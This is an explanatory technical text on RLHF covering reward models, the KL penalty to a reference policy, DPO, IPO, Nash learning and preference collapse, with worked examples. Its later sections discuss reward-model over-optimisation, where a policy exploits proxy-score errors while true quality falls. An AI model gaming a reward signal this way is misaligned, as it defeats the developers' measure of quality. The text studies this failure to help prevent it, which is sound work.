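# Reward models, human preferences and how far a policy may move from its reference

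## Policies, reward models and the distance from a reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices and scores each response, and an optimisation algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Most versions also keep the language model close to the one it started from. Developers choose how close, and a good choice depends on how reliable the scores are.

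### The training pipeline

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense if the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x.

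Developers then train the model further on prompts that people have paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model follows instructions and has roughly the right style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why developers continue training after this step. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. People also find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one.

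The third stage collects comparisons. Liu and his co-authors take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second reply. The record contains the prompt, the two replies and the winner, but not the annotator's reason. Since the winning reply was correct but also longer and more cautious, a model trained on many such records could learn to reward length or caution as readily as accuracy.

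To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts that they will prefer the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 4, about 98%. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, and a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

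The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train the network to maximize the probability of the annotators' recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. In the simplest version, the number is a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes for a prompt and response (4,096 features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

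A reward model outputs a proxy reward, an estimate from limited data that stands in for a better standard, which researchers call the gold reward. In practice nobody can compute people's considered judgement of every response, so experiments often use a larger reward model to provide the gold reward and train a smaller one to imitate it.

The last stage is policy optimisation. The language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

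### The objective and its solution

If the algorithm pursued the score alone, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy could move far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without any real improvement. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for movement away from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

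The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between two identical policies is zero. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. To estimate it during training, a program samples responses from the policy being trained, computes the log-probability of each under that policy and under the reference, subtracts the second from the first, and averages the differences. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, Lambert describes the penalty on this divergence as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, present in most implementations as of 2026.

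The order of the two policies matters because the KL divergence is averaged over the trained policy's responses. It is large when that policy often produces text that the reference would almost never produce. Chi-squared divergence, which squares the probability ratio, grows much faster in this case. Movement away from the reference in any direction, helpful or harmful, is called drift. A smaller penalty strength β permits more drift.

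The objective has an exact solution, which takes three steps to reach. First put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator resembles a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

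$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back in gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*. Its probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

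Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so it doesn't matter that comparisons cannot determine that constant. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π* for any positive β, however high its reward. As β grows very large, π* approaches the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, all the probability gathers on the highest-scoring response that the reference can give. Some developers prefer to set an upper limit on the divergence, called a divergence budget K, and maximise reward within it. If the limit is tight enough to constrain the policy, the solution has the same form, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget.

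### Three responses

A reference policy might give only three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, which the reward model scores 0, 1 and 4. At β = 1, the exponentials of the scores divided by β are 1, 2.72 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.55, and dividing these by their sum of 2.03 gives the new probabilities. At β = 0.5, the third response's exponential is e⁸, about 2,981, and its weight is 29.8, far larger than the other two.

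| Policy | First response (score 0) | Second response (score 1) | Third response (score 4) | KL from reference (nats) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.33 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 3.95 | 3.72 |

When the penalty is halved, a response that the reference gives once in a hundred times becomes one that the trained policy gives nine times in ten. If the scores are right, training is meant to produce this kind of change, and a developer who stopped at β = 1 would give up more than two points of real quality by being too cautious.

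Suppose the 4 is a mistake and the third response is really worth 0, like the first. The reference policy's responses then have an average true worth of 0.29. At β = 1 the average rises to 0.39, because some probability moved from the first response to the second, which is better. At β = 0.5 it falls to 0.07, far below where training began, while the average score more than doubles. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for the regime in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

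The reward model is also most likely to be wrong about the third response, whose score drives nearly all of the movement. If annotators compare pairs of responses drawn from the reference, only about two pairs in a hundred contain that response, so its score rests on the least evidence. The scores, the trained policies and the KL divergences are the same whether the score of 4 is right or wrong. A developer who sees a KL divergence of 3.95 nats on a training chart therefore cannot tell a large success from a large failure without an independent reason to believe or doubt the reward.

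### Best-of-n

Drift does not require training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The selection amounts to a new policy, and its divergence from the reference has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose all possible responses are ranked by score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be the share of the reference's probability that lies below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u. The average logarithm of that factor over best-of-n responses is log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n−1)/n.

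This formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for 4 draws, 1.84 for 16 and only 5.91 for 1,000. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.69 nats, so the method needs a lot of computation to move far from the reference. Researchers like it as a yardstick because the distance depends only on n and there is no training run to monitor. The formula assumes that no two responses tie, and it gives an upper bound where ties or repeats occur. In the three-response example, best-of-100 picks the third response 63% of the time, and the true divergence is 2.72 nats, compared with 3.62 from the formula. Best-of-n also doesn't protect against scoring errors, since a response wrongly scored 4 is selected whenever it appears among the draws.

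### Reasons for staying close

Developers have three separate reasons to keep a policy near its reference: the reward may be wrong, the reference has skills and variety worth keeping, and training is more stable. What follows is mainly about errors in the reward, but the other two reasons are worth discussing here, partly because people often cite them to defend a penalty that is really meant to limit the effects of those errors.

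Other mechanisms also help keep training stable. PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous version. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, which the KL penalty discourages by measuring distance from a fixed reference policy. Lambert describes failed optimisation runs in which the model produces repeated text, sudden switches of language and many special characters. The KL penalty directly discourages all of these by penalising text that is very improbable under the reference policy.

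Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that without a KL penalty the optimal policy gives a single response to each prompt, so minority preferences disappear from its output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to maximising average reward itself, and lists strong KL regularisation among the common remedies. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it may simply hinder learning when the base model is weak.

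The KL penalty is also an imperfect remedy for collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that current methods remain prone to collapse because they minimise a KL divergence that averages over the trained policy's own responses. Responses that have vanished barely affect this average. In the example above, a policy that dropped the second response entirely and kept the other two in the same proportion would be only 0.34 nats from the reference, less than half the divergence of the β = 1 policy, which keeps all three.

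### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

The remaining concern is forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the strongest claim for KL divergence here. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They tested each resulting model on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability.

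Shenfeld and his co-authors found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to label handwritten digits as odd or even and partly forgot how to classify clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in that experiment (R² = 0.96) and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58% in the toy experiment.

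Two details limit what this implies for β. The predictor was KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the original model. This is the reverse of the usual penalty's direction, although the usual direction did nearly as well in the toy experiment, at 0.93. More importantly, the reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small drift to on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model. Each update reweights responses the model is already likely to produce, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards text from elsewhere, which may be very different from its own output. They supported this explanation on the toy task, where they could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the original network's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

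Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree about on-policy data but are less convinced about KL divergence. Across their comparisons on two small models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only about a quarter of the variation. Higher divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, the version with a divergence of 39.3 lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while the version with 48.4 lost 28.9. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0) produced similar gains and losses, except for Llama models on an instruction-following task. Fresh data did reduce forgetting. Even supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when the model generated new training responses at the start of each epoch (one pass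 through the training set).

Later work is less favourable to reinforcement learning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in succession. With a standard algorithm and no penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% on each task just after learning it and 48.5% across all five at the end. With a KL penalty, those figures were 58.7% and 52.2%, but the improvement in retention was not consistent at other model sizes. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that avoiding forgetting in robot models required on-policy learning together with a large pretrained model and a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

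Luo and colleagues explain persuasively why the penalty performed weakly. KL divergence is measured on the training prompts, while forgetting happens on other prompts. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most a constant times the square root of the divergence measured on that task's own prompts. A small divergence on new prompts therefore guarantees a small loss on the old task only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. Any figure for drift likewise describes behaviour on one set of prompts and may be a poor guide to behaviour on another.

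Results are similarly uneven in supervised training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on invented news articles with and without a fairly strong KL penalty. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it. The 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty, and still fell to 27.6 with it.

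Models that drift further from the reference tend to forget more, but raising β does not reliably prevent forgetting. There is better evidence for training on the model's own fresh responses. Doubts about the reward are therefore the main argument for a strict limit on drift.

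## Optimising a learned reward or optimising people's preferences

Reward-model-driven alignment trains a policy to score highly under a reward model learned from people's comparisons, as in RLHF with a reward model. Human-preference-driven alignment trains a policy to produce what people prefer in comparisons, without treating a separate score as the goal. Such methods may fit the policy to the comparisons directly or train it to win comparisons against other policies. Neither term is standard. Researchers more often contrast RLHF with "direct alignment" or "preference optimisation", and they define the boundary differently. A method can differ from RLHF in its objective, in what judges new responses during training, or in how its developers measure success, and people often conflate these differences.

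### Objective, judge and measure of success

The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. It might be an average reward, the likelihood of a set of recorded choices, or the chance of winning a comparison.

The judge evaluates the new responses that the policy produces during training. People rarely do this, because there are far too many responses. In RLHF with PPO, the judge is the reward model. Some other methods use a learned model that compares two responses at a time, and some have no judge and learn only from a fixed set of labelled pairs. Training driven by human preferences therefore doesn't need a human in the loop, and a learned judge of preferences can be wrong just as a reward model can.

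Developers usually measure success by a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a person (or a language model standing in for one) prefers the trained model's response. Win rate and average reward can rank policies differently even when every reward is right. Suppose one policy's responses earn a reward of 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while another policy's responses always earn 1. The first policy has twice the average reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, people prefer the second policy's response in about 58% of comparisons, because a huge lead in reward makes a response only a little more likely to be preferred than a clear lead does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that maximising reward and maximising preference can favour different policies even where the Bradley–Terry model describes people perfectly.

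### Deriving DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the solution of the KL-regularised objective, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

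$$r(x,y) = \beta \, h^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad h^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where h* is the log ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference's.

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to add up Z(x). But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, this leaves

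$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \, [h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)]\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A program can compute everything on the right from two language models. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π* and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

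where h_θ is the same log ratio with π_θ in place of the best policy.

We can check this with the earlier example of three responses. At β = 1, the probability of the second response rose from 0.29 to 0.39 and that of the first fell from 0.70 to 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability, calculated before rounding, are 0.29 and −0.71. They differ by 1, which is the gap between the two scores. Anyone could therefore calculate the gap from the two policies, without seeing the reward model.

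Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the current policy's probabilities, relative to the reference's, favour the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue in their tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

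### The reward that remains

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as removing the need to model rewards explicitly, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it similarly. DPO still has an implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), which a program can compute for any response. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this form can represent every reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore fits a Bradley–Terry reward model whose network is also the policy. If annotators tend to pick longer answers, the implicit reward can become biased towards length, just as a separate reward model can.

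DPO removes the separate reward model, so nothing evaluates the policy's new responses after the comparisons have been collected. The policy can over-optimise its implicit reward much as it would an explicit one.

Both methods also assume that comparisons reveal a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this for tasks with many steps. In one example, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash with only a scrape. The second car has collected less reward so far, but most people would probably prefer its driving. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best available. Their regret model reduces to the usual one when both options start from the same state, follow deterministic steps and run to the end. A complete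 response to a single prompt meets those conditions, but a reply in the middle of a long conversation doesn't, since it can please the user now and cause problems later.

### When DPO and RLHF part company

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the reference policy is good enough. Dividing the optimal policy's probabilities for two responses gives

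$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference gives the rejected response 100 times as often as the preferred one, and the reward gap is 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 2.72 and still gives the rejected one about 37 times as often. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and gives the preferred response about 220 times as often. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs failed this condition.

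The theorem is too strong, because the two halves of its proof assume different data. To show that the methods agree when the condition holds, Yang and colleagues use labels that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the worse response sometimes wins. To show that the methods disagree when it fails, they count only labels on which the better response wins, and observe that widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss. This second argument doesn't use the condition, so it applies equally to pairs that satisfy it. DPO's best gap equals RLHF's when the labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, given enough data and a flexible enough policy, but DPO's gap grows without limit when the labels all go one way. Both results hold whichever response the reference favours.

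Yang and colleagues concede part of this in their appendices, noting that DPO's algebra holds in either case and that RLHF also ends up preferring the worse response when the condition fails. The 45.5% is therefore the share of pairs on which the regularised optimum keeps the reference's wrong ranking, and is weak evidence of how often DPO and RLHF disagree. The figure also depends heavily on scale. The average shift due to reward was only 0.20 nats, which at β = 0.1 means an average reward gap of 0.02, or almost even odds under Bradley–Terry. By comparison, the reference's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so a preferred answer could fail the condition largely because it was longer.

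Their practical warning is still useful, because the DPO loss falls whenever the policy ranks a pair better than the reference did, even if it still ranks the pair wrongly. A developer who watches only the loss may miss the problem. Yang and colleagues tested a version of DPO with an added margin, which pushes harder on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. They first damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from a fifth of the data. From this reference, DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 17.2%, and the margin version reached 27.6%. With the ordinary reference, and an older language model as judge, the figures were much closer, at 25.1% and 26.6%.

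### Unanimous labels and IPO

DPO and RLHF differ when all the labels for a pair favour the same response, which is common. In a dataset with one label per pair, this is true of every pair. Even with three annotators per pair, if 80% of people prefer one response, the annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces pairwise preferences with a reward for each response. The second assumes that the reward model is accurate on responses unlike its training data. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first, which causes a problem when labels are unanimous. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula can only give this preference a probability of 1 if the gap between the rewards of A and B is infinite. Dividing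 that gap by β leaves it infinite, so β no longer restrains the policy. The optimal policy never produces B, however large β is and however common B was in the reference.

The same labels push an explicit reward model towards an infinite gap too, but in practice developers stop training it at some point, so its scores are finite when the KL penalty is applied. DPO fits the reward and moves the policy in the same step, so every increase in the fitted gap also moves the policy further from its reference. Disagreement among annotators would reveal the proper size of the gap. If people always chose the better response, a small advantage and an enormous one would produce identical data, and Knox and colleagues prove that the usual preference model may fail to identify the reward when choices contain no noise.

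Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The reward in a Bradley–Terry model tracks the log-odds of winning, which have no ceiling. IPO works with the probability of winning as it is, without a transformation (hence "identity"), and a probability can't exceed 1. In the form given by Raheja and Pochhi, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta \, [h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)] - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

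As in DPO, h_θ is the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. We write z for β times the difference between the two responses' log ratios. DPO's loss keeps falling as z grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at z = 1 and rises after that. IPO therefore has a target of 1/β for the difference between the log ratios. If a share p of labels favour A over B, IPO's average loss is p(z − 1)² + (1 − p)(z + 1)², which is smallest at z = 2p − 1. DPO's optimum is z = log(p/(1 − p)). The table compares the two optima for a reference that gives A and B equally often.

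| Labels favouring A | DPO: z | IPO: z | DPO: odds of A to B at β = 0.1 | IPO: odds of A to B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 4,800 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3,000 to 1 |
| 100% | unbounded | 1 | unbounded | 22,000 to 1 |

With IPO, β again affects how far the policy drifts, but the drift can still be large. At β = 0.1, unanimous labels still nearly eliminate B. At β = 1, the odds against B would stop at 2.7 to 1. The developer can therefore control the outcome by choosing β, but only for the pairs in the dataset.

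### Preference cycles and Nash learning

IPO and DPO still compare each policy with a fixed reference, whereas Munos and colleagues seek a policy that no other policy can beat. Their main reason is that people's preferences may not fit on a single scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that models like Bradley–Terry require preferences to be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but real preferences can be cyclic, with C beating A.

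Munos and colleagues construct a preference cycle from three equally common types of people choosing among responses A, B and C. The first type always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. On every other pair, each type chooses at random. Between A and B, the first type always picks B and the other two pick it half the time, so B wins two thirds of comparisons. By the same arithmetic, A beats C and C beats B two thirds of the time.

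A reward function would need r(B) > r(A) > r(C) > r(B), which is impossible. The closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. More data would not improve the fit. Small changes in the population also have large effects on the policy. If the first type becomes slightly rarer, the reward model scores A slightly above the others, and a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always gives A. If the first type becomes slightly more common, the policy always gives B. Each of these policies loses to some other response about two thirds of the time.

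Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The objective is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This describes a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own. The players are in the same position, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), which develops a related algorithm, calls such a policy a von Neumann winner. In the three-way cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. If the first type's share falls by a small amount ε and the other two types share the difference, the policy changes gradually,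 giving A and B with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and C with probability 1/3 − ε.

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, draws one response from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and initial policies. It uses the preference model's output for the pair as the reward and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference. Nash learning therefore changes the objective but still relies on a learned model. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less on its training data than a reward model does. A reward model gives each response a single score, which depends on the responses it was compared with in training, while a preference model takes both responses as input. This advantage concerns what each model would learn from unlimited data. With limited data, either can misjudge unfamiliar text.

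### Matching a split or serving the majority

Even a perfect reward doesn't settle what a policy should do when people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(7/3), about 0.85, and the optimal policy's odds of A to B are the reference's odds multiplied by (7/3)^(1/β). If the reference gives A and B equal probability and β = 1, the policy gives A 70% of the time, which matches the split. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favour of A, even though the reward model has made no error. Raheja and Pochhi credit Xiao and colleagues with the name "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where there is no KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues found that it most disadvantages groups that are underrepresented in the preference data.

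β = 1 matches the split only because the reference was even. If the reference gave B 90% of the time, the trained policy would give A only about 21% of the time. A developer could match preferences regardless of the reference by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's responses are. Maximising the average reward plus the entropy gives each response a probability proportional to eʳ, and the odds of A to B are 7 to 3 again. But that also removes the reference that kept nonsense improbable, so the reward model would have to score every possible string of tokens correctly.

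On questions of fact, the policy should not match the split in people's choices, because if the 30% made a mistake, the policy would repeat it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold without stating it in half of its answers.

Majority rule also does well on matters of taste, at least on average. If the policy can't tell which kind of user is asking, always giving A satisfies 70% of users. Giving A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies only 58%, because many users get the answer they don't prefer.

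The case for matching is that always giving A fails the same 30% of people every time. On a moral or political question, a widely used model that did this would almost never present their view. Munos and colleagues say that the evenly mixed solution to their three-way cycle reflects the diversity of preferences better than a policy that always gives one response. But Nash learning doesn't generally protect minorities. With only two responses and a 70/30 split, always giving A wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the equilibrium without a penalty is also to always give A.

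Serving the majority is the better aim when disagreement comes from error, but there is a stronger case for matching when people really want different things. Ordinary comparison data may not be enough to tell these situations apart. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. When people do want different things, asking the user or explaining both views in one response would often be better than either serving the majority or matching.

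### How far each target moves the policy

When a policy is trained to maximise a learned reward, only the penalty in the objective limits how far it moves from its reference, so the right distance depends mainly on how much developers can trust the reward.

Preference matching has a natural stopping point. With the even reference and the 70/30 split, the matching policy is 0.08 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, the policy collapses almost completely but is still only 0.69 nats from the reference. That collapse is a failure even though the reward is perfect, and a developer could easily overlook the difference between two such small distances on a training chart.

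How far a Nash policy should move from its reference depends on where training begins. In the three-way cycle, a reference that gives A, B and C equally often is already at the equilibrium and needs no drift. If the reference gave A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, reaching the even mixture would take 1.98 nats, while collapsing to A alone would take only 0.02. A tight divergence budget would then allow the collapse but rule out the even mixture, which is fairer.

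DPO limits drift least, since its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between two responses. If the preferred response becomes 10 times rarer and the rejected one 1,000 times rarer, the loss improves, and the probability they lose goes to responses that nobody compared. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO often produced policies that gave even preferred responses almost no probability. IPO limits the gap but does not stop both responses from becoming rarer. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. They describe a hybrid method by Song and colleagues that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's fresh responses, where drift into uncompared text would appear.

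## How true quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away

In the three-response example, a single wrong score made the policy slightly better at first and then much worse than its reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real language models at OpenAI. Most later work on over-optimisation uses their experimental design, their curves or both.

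### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues needed precise estimates of quality at many points to plot true quality against distance. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the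 gold model. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Gold rewards are in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score of the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Gold scores for single prompts are erratic, and this one recovered with more draws. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

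### Measuring distance by the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues plotted reward against d = √KL. To see why the square root is natural, suppose the scores of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its score, which shifts the distribution of scores without changing its width. A shift of s produces a KL of s²/(2σ²) nats, so a policy at a given KL raises its average score by σ√(2·KL), or about 1.41σd. Doubling the gain therefore requires four times the KL.

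*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that this is also an upper bound on the true gain in a simple model with independent, normally distributed gold rewards. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, although they could not find a formula that fitted those scores well.

### The two fitted curves

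The gold scores were easier to fit. For best-of-n, the gain over the starting policy was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, with different values for each method. The literature also uses β for the penalty strength, which is a different quantity.

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β sets how fast the gains shrink. The slope at distance d is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β. The peak is therefore at a KL of α²/4β², and its height is α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws to reach.

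| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.71 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 0.61 |

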